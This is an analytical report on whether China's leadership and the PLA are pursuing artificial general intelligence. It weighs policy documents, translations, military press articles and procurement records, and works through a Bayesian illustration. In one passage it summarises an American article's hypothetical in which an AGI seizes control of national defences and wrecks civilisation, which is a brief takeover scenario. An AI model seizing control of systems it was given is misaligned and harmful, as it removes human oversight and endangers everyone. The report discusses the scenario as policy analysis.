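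The AI+ plan is poor evidence for the reading of Johnson, who describes its contents as "AGI-adjacent" and "applied AGI". Its targets are for AI adoption, 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* points out that the plan also promises AI will "comprehensively empower" development by 2030, using the Chinese verb 赋能. Seven months earlier, Rong and Hu had rejected this word, used for "enabling" technology, as a description of AGI. The government's main civilian plan thus adopted the view of AI that the military article disputed, which makes it hard to fit both into one pattern.

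Johnson is still right that adoption and AGI research can support each other. But a government with no interest in AGI would also publish adoption plans, so we can't infer from the plans whether China's government is interested in it. The evidence that holds up after the translation test is that the Chinese state funds some AGI research and that a few local governments probably meant AGI when they used the term.

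### The case that China's leaders want adoption

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, writes in *Does China care about AGI?* (2026) that Chinese and American policymakers broadly agree on what is at stake in quantum computing, fusion and space, and that both think AI is extremely important. He finds it puzzling, then, that the Chinese government seems not to care about a race to AGI, while the idea that AGI could be close strongly motivates policymakers in Washington.

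Chan's essay, published in the newsletter High Capacity, also examines the Beijing measures that Johnson cites. Chan finds that they use "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably, offer the same support for computing, data, models and applications as any other AI policy, and do not describe a radical transformation of society. A government that expected machines to match people at most intellectual work would surely have at least mentioned jobs.

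Chan (2026) flatly told a US House of Representatives committee on 16 April 2026 that Chinese policymakers do not aim to achieve AGI and want to use AI as a general-purpose technology that improves many industries. Chan said Chinese companies are competing to make models cheaper to run, to get people to adopt them, and to put AI into cars, robots and other machines. They do so partly because government policy favours it and partly because they have fewer advanced chips and less money than their American rivals.

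Chan also testified that China does have something like a Manhattan Project, the American crash programme that built the atomic bomb, but for semiconductors. The latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls, with chips as a particular focus. Chinese leaders are evidently able to write about a technology as an emergency, but they have not written about AGI that way. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a country that meant to build AGI later would also want advanced chips first.

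Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, made a related case in June 2025 in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. According to the translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, he found little evidence that the Chinese government was directing an effort to build AGI, and argued that the story of a race served the interests of Western companies. One of his co-authors on a later paper gives an example in Transformer. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned officials from American intelligence agencies about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", and said that his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

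A company's interest in a claim does not make the claim false, so the argument also needs evidence about China. According to the same article, China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all of which changed the world over decades as people found uses for them. An essay in American Affairs calls this perhaps the most influential Chinese view of AI in both practice and policy.

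Urgency also matters, because a government can want AGI eventually without hurrying to build it. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presents the dispute as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The verdict, which *Comprehensive up to date resources* quotes, favours the Skeptic, mainly because there was no clear evidence that senior Chinese policymakers expected AGI soon. The Believer's best point was that DeepSeek's success had started to change the discussion.

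The adoption case is weakest on whether China's military is pursuing AGI, which is the question that matters most for weapons. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged having no insight into China's defence sector. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for defence and attack, but that leaves open whether any of them is interested in AGI. A secret military project would not appear in a plan for hospitals and factories, so the absence of AGI from such plans is good evidence about economic policy but weak evidence about the PLA. This does not make a secret project likely, and a large one would need computing power that is hard to hide.

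Rong and Hu's article slightly supports the adoption case. They open by arguing against the "enabling" view of AI, probably because some of their readers still held it.

### Chinese companies that aim at AGI

Several heads of Chinese AI companies say openly that they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has called AGI the company's destination. Zhang Peng, who runs Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), has said that the company exists to find out what AGI ultimately is. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, has said that AGI is certain to arrive and that the ultimate goal is superhuman AI.

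Chan quotes some of these statements. Chan's Brookings commentary, *China is running multiple AI races*, treats Liang and Wu as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than its American counterpart. Qian thinks the list is longer and includes the founder of the company MiniMax, researchers at ByteDance and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and several of China's most eminent computer scientists. Some of this talk is advertising, and Zhang gave one interview about AGI just before Zhipu sold shares to the public. But the same doubt applies to American executives, and few people conclude from it that American companies are not trying to build AGI.

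None of this refutes Chan's claim about policymakers, but it makes the claim less reassuring, because a government that isn't aiming at AGI could still get it from a company that is. In October 2026 the party leadership and the State Council issued joint guidelines on advanced industries, which Xinhua published. They allow a company's research project to become a national project if it meets the country's strategic needs, and they encourage capable private companies to lead major state research tasks. These passages are not specifically about AI, but they describe how the state could quickly take over sponsorship of AGI once a company had made it look achievable. The PLA could then ask for its share.

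Qian raises a problem for anyone who searches documents for the term AGI. Many American AI companies expect to reach AGI through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Some Chinese laboratories are doing similar work without calling it that, and an analyst who counted references to AGI would have missed the following two examples. In September 2025 the state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute published research on a system that feeds records of its own work back into its training and that had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. The institute described this in the terms of the AI+ plan. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code, and it did not mention self-improvement either.

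Many of the Chinese scientists whom Qian quotes also believe that AGI has to learn by acting in the physical world. To them, the robots that Chan lists under "physical integration" are part of the route to AGI, but the government probably supports robots because China's workforce is shrinking. Qian found state-backed laboratories using the AI+ plan to justify research that they think of as leading to AGI, so a grant that an official approves as adoption policy can fund what the scientist considers AGI research. This is the best reply to Chan, and it holds even if the leadership has decided nothing about AGI.

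### The Five-Year Plan of March 2026

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, contains the term. In Qian's translation, it encourages innovation in several kinds of AI, including embodied AI and AI agents, and calls for the country to "explore pathways toward the development of" 通用人工智能. The plan's next sentence promotes general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and industry-specific models.

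Specialists disagree about how to translate this. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Johanna Costigan translates it as "general-purpose AI" and contrasts that with the American idea of human-like intelligence. Paul Triolo, in the same collection, translates it as "artificial general intelligence". Qian does too, and argues that the plan must mean something other than general-purpose models because it deals with those separately.

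Qian's argument is good. General-purpose models already exist, and the planners want companies to deploy them, so something whose "pathways" remain to be explored must be further off. AGI is the better translation here, although the passage doesn't mention human ability, which would have settled the matter. The passage is also the clearest mention of AGI in any of the national documents in this dispute, and it appeared five months after Johnson's article.

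The commitment is small, however. Martin Chorzempa, another of DigiChina's contributors, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one, but AGI appears in only one clause. "Explore" is also weak language compared with the "extraordinary measures" for chips. Qian notes that the plan's executive summary omits AGI. The government's work report for 2026, which sets out the year's tasks, does not mention it either. Costigan infers that officials regard AGI as worth researching over several years but not as pressing.

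Given this clause, Chan's testimony the following month was slightly too strong. AGI is not the main goal of Chinese AI policy, but the government has now included research toward it in the country's most important planning document. The plan is not evidence of a race, and the clause does not mention the armed forces.

### Official statements since the summer of 2026

At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi supported open-source AI, asked for AI to remain under human control, defended cultural diversity and called for a larger role for the United Nations, according to the official summary in ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). According to The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026), Xi also compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, and to a powerful horse that needs a rider. A Xinhua review of Xi's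 main statements on AI since 2018, published two days before the speech, includes the instruction 突出应用导向, "give prominence to application", and does not mention AGI.

The October 2026 guidelines continue in this direction. In the text Xinhua published, their passage on AI covers the AI+ plan, smart cars, AI phones, humanoid robots, core technology and safety. A separate list of future industries includes quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain-computer interfaces and embodied AI, but not AGI. The guidelines also warn officials against investment bubbles and "swarm-like" rushes into new technology, and threaten to hold them responsible for large losses, according to The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026). Leaders who thought a decisive technology was about to arrive would probably worry less about waste.

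According to one sentence in the guidelines, AI should lead a change in how scientists do research and make research more efficient. This is the closest that recent civilian policy comes to Rong and Hu's claim that AGI would accelerate science, but existing AI could do much of what the sentence describes, and the sentence is not about weapons.

Chinese diplomats have mostly talked about cooperation. In September 2026 several heads of American AI companies called for slower development, and one of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, warned that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" served nobody, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). The next day Guo called for stronger safeguards to stop AI from "getting out of control",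 in the words of ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Rong and Hu had raised the same fear of losing control in *PLA Daily* twenty months earlier. Still, a government that was secretly racing would also tell foreigners it wanted cooperation, so the documents that instruct Chinese officials deserve more weight.

China's policy on releasing AI models may be more revealing. Many Chinese laboratories publish their best models for anyone to download, including foreign armed forces. If the leadership expected the next few models to bring a lasting military advantage, it would have a strong reason to stop this. In July the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to stop, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), but the press reported that the government was considering limits on the export of advanced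 models. Such limits would be better evidence of a change of mind than another speech, because Chinese companies would lose customers and influence abroad.

### Positions between the two

The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* accepts most of the adoption case and thinks Johnson relied too heavily on an ambiguous term. But the translator believes Chan and Ó hÉigeartaigh left out evidence from the military's own discussions. Rong and Hu's article shows that by January 2025 people inside the PLA were already treating AGI as quite unlike ordinary technology. The translator concludes that it would be wrong to assume that nobody at the highest levels in China thinks strategically about AGI.

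That warning is fair, but the article can't show that anyone at those levels does. The translator found no visible follow-on to the article, and Sun Bolin's reuse of its questions in 2026 hardly counts as one. Outsiders can't tell whether few colleagues were interested or the discussion continued in secret.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also takes a middle position in *Superpowers and AGI* (August 2026), which considers four interpretations of China's policy and concludes that the truth is a messy and changing mixture of them. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it is not the "North Star" of Chinese AI as it is in Silicon Valley, and it may never be.

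This fits the Five-Year Plan better than Johnson's or Chan's account, since a clause about exploring AGI is what one would expect from a government whose interest is growing slowly. CNAS adds that building AGI would not be enough to make either country dominant. The country would also have to turn it into something useful at a reasonable cost. CNAS considers new military capabilities only one of five ways AGI could shift the balance of power.

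### What each mistake would cost

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to acquire AGI. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* cites this recommendation to show why it matters to judge China's intentions correctly. If China has no such programme, the United States would have no competitor in the race, at least at first.

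If the United States began a crash AGI programme because it wrongly believed China was racing to build AGI, China might soon join the race. Rong and Hu already want the PLA to guard against an adversary's surprise strike with AGI, and an American programme would give them a strong argument for a Chinese one. American analysts would then have real evidence for a belief that began as a mistake. As Transformer explains, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of the race dangerous because people who believe it may make it come true.

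A Chinese analyst could make Johnson's argument about the United States with fewer translation problems, since the commission referred explicitly to AGI in English. But the analyst would be wrong to treat the recommendation as American policy, because the commission only gives advice. PLA authors can make this mistake just as foreign readers of *PLA Daily* can.

Overestimating China's aims also weakens people who want safety rules. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said that the American AI Action Plan, whose first line declares a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for those in China who argue for guardrails. Overestimation also harms safety talks. After Amodei wrote an essay proposing both cooperation with China and continued limits on its access to chips, the state-run *Global Times* called it a "Cold War playbook", according to People Matters' *Beijing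 hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*. In the same report, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like to Chinese officials while the United States restricts their computing power.

Governments that underestimate China's aims risk being surprised. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* reports that the United States and its allies lacked the means to follow Chinese AGI research closely enough to make sound decisions, and it describes its own work as a single local effort in need of a permanent sponsor. Governments that are sure China isn't interested have little reason to fund such work. They might also see the limits on chip exports as ordinary trade protection and drop them. The translator mentions whether to keep those limits as one of the decisions at stake.

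The most likely surprise in weapons development may come without a national AGI programme. If a Chinese company built a system that could do most engineering work, PLA institutes could copy it onto their isolated networks and start designing weapons with it without first changing any planning document. Analysts watching only for a new policy would notice late, perhaps when the weapons appeared.

Governments can partly guard against both mistakes. Following Chinese research closely and talking regularly to Chinese officials would be worthwhile whether or not China is pursuing AGI, and CNAS recommends versions of both. It also recommends that the United States run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Those preparations would be useful if Johnson is right, but if Chan is right, they could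 help persuade a Chinese government with a mild interest in AGI that it needs to hurry.

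## How much an article by a military academic can prove

Johnson and Chan both base their arguments about China's intentions on government documents, which at least contain instructions for officials. Rong and Hu's article is not an order, but it is still evidence, because both writers are at a university that answers to the CMC and the CMC's newspaper printed it. Its weight depends on why academics write such articles, what editors check before printing them, and how often the ideas have later become policy.

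### A ranking of PLA sources

In *China Strategic Perspectives*, a US National Defense University series, Godwin and Miller (2013) ranked Chinese statements by who makes them. The party's general secretary outranks other Politburo members, who outrank provincial party chiefs. In the armed forces, the CMC outranks the heads of departments, who outrank regional commanders. Among newspapers, only *People's Daily*, the paper of the party's Central Committee, represents the regime's views, mainly in its editorials and "commentator articles". Its signed articles are not authoritative in this sense. *PLA Daily* has its own editorials and commentator articles, but these rank at least a step lower. Rong and Hu's signed article in *PLA Daily* ranks below everything on the scale.

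Godwin and Miller built the scale to detect threats of war. During the border crisis with Vietnam in 1978, China's protests came first from local officials and later from the foreign ministry. On 25 December, *People's Daily* told Vietnam in an editorial that it had "gone far enough", and China attacked less than eight weeks later. Governments want their threats to be noticed but often prefer not to talk about new weapons they are building, so the scale needs some adjustment for technology.

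*People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts*, by Burke, Gunness and colleagues, describes a similar order for military thought. The party's military theory, which each leader adds to, is at the top, followed by the strategic guidelines that the CMC issues and then the doctrine on how the PLA should fight. In *Observations on PLA Studies*, Mattis (2015) reports a rule that the research organisation CNA developed for judging how authoritative a book is. An authoritative book is likely to have principal editors and an editorial committee, and several PLA departments will have agreed on the text. A book with individually named authors probably carries less authority.

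Together these rules give roughly the following ranking, from most to least authoritative:

| Source | Example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speeches and CMC documents | Xi's speech to the 2017 party congress | What the leadership has endorsed or ordered |
| Official doctrine and textbooks | *The Science of Military Strategy* | What the PLA teaches its officers |
| Signed commentary in *PLA Daily* | Rong and Hu on AGI | What its editors think officers may usefully read |
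| Journal articles | Tong and Huang in *National Defense Technology* | What specialists are studying or proposing |
| Individuals' books, talks and interviews | Wu Mingxi's *Intelligent Wars* and eight talks on it | What one person thinks |

The order of the rows in the middle of the table is not strict. Morris (2026) writes in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* that *China Military Science* and *Military Art*, both from the Academy of Military Sciences, are arguably the most authoritative PLA journals. An article in one of them by the head of a PLA university, like Zhu Xiaoqian's of August 2026, probably deserves more weight than a lecturer's column in *PLA Daily*. The author's office can also matter more than the outlet. The article Xu Qiliang signed in *People's Daily* in November 2020 mattered because he was then a CMC vice chairman explaining policy.

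The documents at the top of the table are the least available to foreigners. CNA's *The PLA's New Joint Doctrine* reports that Xinhua announced the CMC's guidelines on joint operations on 13 November 2020, but the PLA has never released the full text. The standard textbook on campaigns dates from 2006, before intelligentization. PLA contacts recently suggested to Morris that no new edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* was coming. Analysts therefore rely heavily on *PLA Daily*, which is published daily and easy to get. This helps explain why its articles are so prominent in foreign studies of Chinese military AI, but it is a poor reason to give them more weight.

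### What an editor's approval means

In February 2026 The Washington Times (2026) reported that an "internal Chinese military report" had revealed the PLA's emphasis on air war with stealth aircraft and drones. The PLA's own newspaper had printed the document, an article by the military author Chai Shan, the previous September. A US Air Force think tank had translated it and said it had "the imprimatur of orthodoxy".

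That description is fair if "orthodoxy" means the range of opinions an officer may express. An editor who prints an article has presumably judged that its subject is permitted, that it does not attack the party or a settled policy, and that it reveals no secrets. Approval does not mean that the CMC agrees with the article or will fund its recommendations. *PLA Daily* printed the "humans plan and AI executes" article and Rong and Hu's doubts about control within three weeks of each other, and it is very unlikely that the leadership was announcing both as its plan for AI.

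Approval does not even guarantee that the facts are right, as Rong and Hu's mistake about Cornell shows.

The same pages also carry official explanations. After the PLA adopted new rules on military theory in January 2026, the Military Forum section, which had published Rong and Hu's article, ran a series called "Study and Implement the Regulations on Military Theory Work". Articles in that series are good evidence of policy because they explain an existing document. Readers can usually tell official explanations from other articles by checking whether the author cites an order or decision. Rong and Hu cite none that calls for work on AGI.

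Mattis adds that PLA authors often do not distinguish what the PLA has from what it would like to have. A sentence such as "intelligent swarms attack from several directions" could describe an exercise, a plan or a hope. Mattis concludes that most published opinions on tactics and methods do not state the PLA's intentions.

### Why military academics publish

Some academics write to advise. An army that wants to fight quickly and in a coordinated way needs its officers to discuss equipment and tactics, and Mattis thinks they can only do this in open publications. Advice is hard to use as evidence of what an army is doing, because people seldom urge an organisation to do what it already does. When Rong and Hu ask the PLA to understand the concept of AGI and study it deeply, they probably thought it had not yet done so. There might have been a secret programme they didn't know about, but then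 their article would not be evidence of it.

Careers and money are also motives. *PLA Reshapes Military Theory Development System for Future Warfare* (Tang, 2026) describes the rules on military theory that took effect in March 2026. *PLA Daily* says they should correct "self-directed agendas, shortsightedness, and exaggeration" in theoretical research. That complaint suggests many theorists had been choosing their own subjects and overselling the results. An academic who hopes for promotion or a grant has good reason to present a new technology as revolutionary and the PLA's response as too slow.

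Under the new system, units will submit their needs up the chain of command. Research teams will compete for some projects, and others will go directly to suitable units. Managers will follow each project from approval and budgeting through evaluation, and the evaluation panels will include the people expected to use the results. If this works, an article from an assigned project will be better evidence than Rong and Hu's, because someone higher up will have chosen or approved its subject. But the PLA also wants to protect early ideas that few people yet accept and to screen independent research. Speculative articles will therefore continue to appear, and readers may not be able to tell them from articles from assigned projects.

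Many authors are reporting on foreign ideas. NIDS found that Chinese discussions of intelligent warfare often cite American and Russian precedents, such as a 2013 American roadmap for robotics. Chai Shan's article lists "mosaic warfare" among the new types of war, but the term came from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, so it partly reflects American ideas and is weaker evidence of Chinese plans. Rong and Hu likewise draw on Hinton, Blainey and an American wargame study.

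A few authors may write for foreign readers. Mattis warns that some Chinese military figures deliberately distort the facts to deter an enemy or rouse the public. The January 2025 article by Rong and Hu shows little sign of this. A threat would need to mention a Chinese capability, and the article mentions none that involves AGI.

### How intelligentization became policy

Ideas from this literature sometimes become policy, and intelligentization is the best example in AI. By June 2017, PLA academics and officers were already writing about it, as was Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, a much more powerful figure who directed the CMC's science and technology commission. He believed that the world was "entering the era of intelligentization", according to The Strategy Bridge.

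Xi endorsed the development of military intelligentization in October 2017, but a month later Kania (2017), in *Battlefield Singularity*, observed that the PLA did not appear to have a formal, official strategy for AI, and thought that technical and command officers probably disagreed about it. The 2015 defence white paper described war only as moving towards informatization, and intelligentized warfare first appeared in the 2019 edition. The CMC also adopted new strategic guidelines in 2019, but Fravel and Wuthnow (2022), in *China’s military strategy for a ‘new era’*, found more continuity than change in them.

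The decisive year was 2020, and Pekingnology's *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines* (2020) traces the steps. In July, Xi told a Politburo study session that intelligentization should guide the PLA alongside mechanization and informatization. On 3 November, the party published a proposal for the next five-year plan that called for the PLA to develop all three together. On 26 November, Xu Qiliang explained in *People's Daily* that mechanization was the basis, informatization would lead and intelligentization gave the direction. The idea went from a general's forecast to a party document in less than three and a half years.

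Academics then had to work out what Xu's formula meant, and some had already begun. According to Iida, Yuan Yun and colleagues at the Academy of Military Sciences proposed in April 2019 that AI's role should depend on the level of command. AI would take over many tactical decisions, such as those in air defence, and make some of the decisions in planning campaigns. In strategy it would only assist, and people would decide when to start and end a war. Xu's formula doesn't specify how to divide these decisions. The party had adopted a direction without necessarily accepting any particular academic's proposal about who should give the order to fire.

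The National Defense University published a new edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* the same year. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer 2025), a short paper by a doctoral student in business administration, calls the book a decisive turn that made intelligentized warfare the PLA's dominant picture of future war. Morris, who has studied the PLA for much longer, thinks the book added sections on new technologies but mostly repeated the thinking of earlier editions. He considers the 2013 edition from the Academy of Military Sciences more authoritative.

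The two accounts are partly compatible, since a textbook can add a new subject without changing most of its strategy. But Mayer's stronger claim doesn't fit well with the other evidence. In November 2020 Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at the Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that the PLA's intelligent development had "just started". The textbook is good evidence that intelligentization had become part of officers' education, but weaker evidence that it had displaced older ideas.

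Mayer also writes that the PLA regards AGI as an extension of intelligentization and would be more willing than democracies to field it early. The source for the first claim is a Chinese journal article from 2024, four years after the textbook. When a paper about doctrine cites a journal article, readers may give the article more authority than it has.

Anyone who dismissed the articles on intelligentization in mid-2017 because academics had written them would soon have been proved wrong, so academic writing can help show what the PLA might adopt. But AGI has less support now than intelligentization had then. No head of a CMC department is known to have spoken in favour of it, and the latest five-year plan's clause on exploring pathways to AGI is in the civilian part. Generalising from intelligentization alone would also be a mistake, because people mostly trace the history of ideas that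 succeeded.

### *Unrestricted Warfare* and the doctrine of 1999

*Unrestricted Warfare* (超限战) is probably the PLA book best known abroad. Qiao Liang and Wang Xiangsui, two air force colonels, published it in 1999 with the PLA's literature and arts press. They argued that a country could also fight with finance, computer networks, law and the media, and that war was no longer mainly about armed force. Foreign writers have often presented the book as China's plan for defeating the United States. The English title encourages this reading. *Peaceful Rise through Unrestricted Warfare* (Small Wars Journal, 2010) calls that title somewhat misleading and translates the Chinese as "War Beyond Rules".

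The PLA adopted a different doctrine in the same year. According to a paper from the Rising Powers Initiative, the CMC issued many directives on fighting campaigns and battles in June 1999. Burke and colleagues report that a committee had spent four years on them and that Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, signed them. The directives dealt mainly with joint operations by the services. The doctrine of the time also emphasised attacking stealth aircraft, cruise missiles and helicopters, and defending against precision strikes, electronic warfare and reconnaissance. The later strategic guidelines that Burke and colleagues list, from 2004 and 2015, are about information technology in war. None of these documents adopts unrestricted warfare.

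The book still had some relevance, however. According to the 2010 article in Small Wars Journal, it was more than an intellectual exercise, though not a "master plan". In 2003 the PLA officially adopted the "three warfares", which use public opinion, psychology and law against an opponent and overlap with part of what the colonels recommended. A later author in Small Wars Journal, who believes that China is already at war with the United States, quotes Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies as writing in 2020 that the PLA "has proposed" methods such as unrestricted warfare. That is accurate if "the PLA" means two of its colonels, but it doesn't show that the CMC accepted their proposal. The overlap with the three warfares also doesn't show that the book led to that policy.

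In 1999, a foreign analyst who wanted to know how the PLA would fight would have learned more from an announcement about operations regulations than from the colonels' book. The book had no editorial committee or CMC order behind it, so an analyst following CNA's rule would have correctly given the announcement more weight.

Another book, *Long-Distance Operations*, was a better guide to what the PLA later did. Written by a strategist at the Academy of Military Sciences, it urged the PLA in 2007 to fight the enemy far from China. In a study for the US Army War College, Wortzel calls the book aspirational but shows that new weapons and major exercises later moved the PLA in that direction. Other PLA books of the time had made similar proposals. Agreement among several authors was better evidence of the PLA's direction than any single text, and the exercises were better still, because the PLA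 spent money and time on them.

### The inference in numbers

The question about any piece of evidence is how much likelier it would be if China had a programme than if it did not. Bayes' theorem turns the answer into a probability. Let *p* be the chance of a programme before seeing the evidence, *a* the chance of seeing the evidence if there is a programme, and *b* the chance of seeing it if there is none. Then:

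chance after the evidence = (*p* × *a*) ÷ (*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*)

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 percent chance that the PLA has a dedicated AGI weapons programme. An article like Rong and Hu's is 90 percent likely if the programme exists, since some academic would probably write about the subject. It is 60 percent likely if there is no programme, since academics write about AGI anyway.

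Of 1,000 hypothetical cases, 200 have a programme, and 180 of those produce an article. The other 800 have no programme, but 480 of them still produce an article. Of the 660 cases with an article, 180 have a programme, or about 27 percent. An article therefore raises the analyst's estimate that a programme exists from 20 percent to about 27 percent.

Suppose the analyst instead finds a purchasing record, such as a PLA order for a system to design weapons with AGI. Because of secrecy, the chance of finding such a record might be only 30 percent if a programme exists, and perhaps 3 percent if none does. Finding it raises the chance that a programme exists to 71 percent. Although the record is less likely than the article in both cases, it is stronger evidence because it is ten times as likely with a programme as without one, while the article is only one and a half times as likely.

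Secrecy can make the article evidence against a programme. If China had a programme, censors might stop academics from discussing AGI and weapons, which would cut the chance of such an article appearing from 90 percent to 50. The article would then be less likely with a programme than without one, so seeing it would lower the chance of a programme to 17 percent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from American journals and concluded that the United States was secretly working on a bomb.

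The starting point matters as much as the evidence:

| Chance before | After the article | After the article, with secrecy | After the purchasing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 4% | 34% |
| 20% | 27% | 17% | 71% |
| 50% | 60% | 45% | 91% |

For a reader who already thinks a programme is 50 percent likely to exist, the article raises that to 60 percent. The reader may feel that the article has proved the programme exists, but they had most of that confidence before reading it.

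The figure of 60 percent for an article appearing without a programme is plausible because *PLA Daily* publishes so much. If each of the roughly 370 articles in Takagi's survey had a 1 in 400 chance of being about AGI for reasons unconnected with any programme, the chance of at least one that year would be about 60 percent. An analyst who searches hundreds of articles for the most alarming one should therefore expect to find something alarming even if no programme exists.

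Counting articles can mislead even more, because PLA academics borrow from one another, as Sun Bolin did from Rong and Hu. Ten independent articles, each with the same effect as the first, would raise the chance from 20 percent to 94, but a borrowed passage should barely change the estimate.

Failing to find a purchasing record is weaker evidence than finding one. On the same numbers, the chance that a programme exists falls only from 20 percent to 15, because a secret programme would usually leave no public record. Even that drop assumes a competent search of the places where a record would appear.

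### The same test on American articles

In February 2026, Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, called for the "Free World" to win the race to AGI. Zweibelson considers AGI a weapon beyond even nuclear arms and wants sanctions and trade restrictions to keep China and Russia from reaching it first. That August, in Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order*, James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, predicted that AI will entirely control military operations, at least in the decisive early battles, and that any country that insists on keeping humans involved will lose. Under this scenario, people would still decide whether to start the war and would write the instructions that the machines follow.

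A Chinese analyst could use these articles to build an alarming case. Both authors write for military readers, and Lacey teaches at a military college. One wants the United States to reach AGI before China does, and the other wants to let AGI fight. The analyst might add that the press belongs to the Marine Corps' university and conclude that the United States plans to let AGI run its wars.

Some of the analyst's conclusions would be right. The articles show that people who teach or write for American officers take AGI seriously, that at least one of them sees it as a contest with China, and that a military press will publish such views. Lacey also gives facts about software already in use, such as the United States' use of AI to help plan and carry out more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days. The analyst could check those facts and learn something about present capabilities.

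The conclusion about American plans would not follow. Lacey's article carries a notice that the opinions are the author's alone and do not reflect the position of the Department of Defense or the Marine Corps. Zweibelson complains that governments are not prepared for AGI, which he would be unlikely to do if his government were carrying out his plan. The two also differ about the danger. Zweibelson opens with a story in which an American AGI takes control of the country's defences and, within hours, the American and Chinese systems wreck civilisation. Lacey mostly assumes that the machines will follow their instructions.

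Zweibelson uses "AGI" for an intellect far beyond the human level, while Lacey uses it for AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people and treats superintelligence as the next step. If a Chinese translator used one term for both, readers would have trouble telling which meaning was intended, as Americans do with 通用人工智能.

Rong and Hu's article may reveal more about official thinking than Lacey's does, because China and the United States control their military press differently. An American professor can publish an article that the Pentagon dislikes and attach a disclaimer, while an editor at *PLA Daily* may be punished for printing the wrong thing.

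Tight control makes it very unlikely that *PLA Daily* would give a full page to an argument that the leadership had forbidden. But nobody is known to have forbidden articles about AGI, and a call to study it violates no policy. Readers can learn most from what censors permit when a subject is near the limit of what the party allows, and AGI does not seem to be such a subject.

In the illustrative figures, suppose stricter editors lower the chance of the article appearing without a programme from 60 percent to 45. The article would then raise the chance of a programme from 20 percent to 33, instead of to 27. But strict editors also protect secrets. Since February 2025, according to Morris, Chinese rules have banned the online publication of military secrets and undisclosed information about the defence industry. If such control also cut the chance of the article appearing with a programme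 to 50 percent, the article would raise the chance of a programme only from 20 percent to 22.

Official control of the newspaper matters more when its articles repeat a phrase. A run of *PLA Daily* commentator articles using a new phrase probably means that someone has approved it, especially if *People's Daily* uses it too, whereas a dozen American editors who use the same phrase in a month may be following a fashion. This happened with intelligentization at the end of 2020, when the party's proposal, the defence ministry's spokesperson, a CMC vice chairman and *PLA Daily* all called for the same three-part development within a month. Nothing comparable has followed Rong and Hu's article on AGI.

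## Whether spending, programmes and computing power match the writings

An army building AGI for weapons work would need money, facilities and staff for it. An article like Rong and Hu's costs almost nothing, so purchases, budgets and the movements of researchers are better evidence of what China's leaders have committed to. It is easy to find a pattern in such records afterwards, so the list of what to look for should be written before the records are examined.

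### Signs to expect from an AGI weapons programme

| Sign | What it would look like | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated institute | A body under the CMC whose assigned task is general intelligence | An institute for military AI of every kind |
| Large computing purchases | Tens of thousands of advanced chips for one military user | Weather forecasting, code-breaking or running existing models |
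| Recruitment of frontier researchers | People who have trained leading models move to a military employer | Ordinary hiring for software work |
| Contracts for AI-led weapons design | A request for a system that proposes, tests and revises designs by itself | Software that helps engineers with one component |
| Sudden silence in journals | Authors who wrote about AGI, or whole research groups, stop publishing | A change of fashion, or a ban on a wider subject |

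How much public evidence to expect depends on whether the PLA plans to build AGI itself or adapt a system built by a Chinese company. It would need far fewer chips and researchers to adapt a system than to build one, and the only public evidence might then be a few contracts for design work.

### What the PLA has asked companies to supply

The PLA publishes many of its requests for bids, partly to reach companies that have never worked for it. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul of CSET (2026), draws on more than 9,000 unclassified requests related to AI from January 2023 to December 2024. It focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting.

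PLA units wanted software that combines data from satellites, drones and ships, picks out submarines in sonar recordings, and predicts unrest from news and social media. One unit asked for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another wanted a deepfake system with a library of video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. Most of these requests concern finding things and deciding faster, and RAND's survey found PLA engineers writing about the same subjects.

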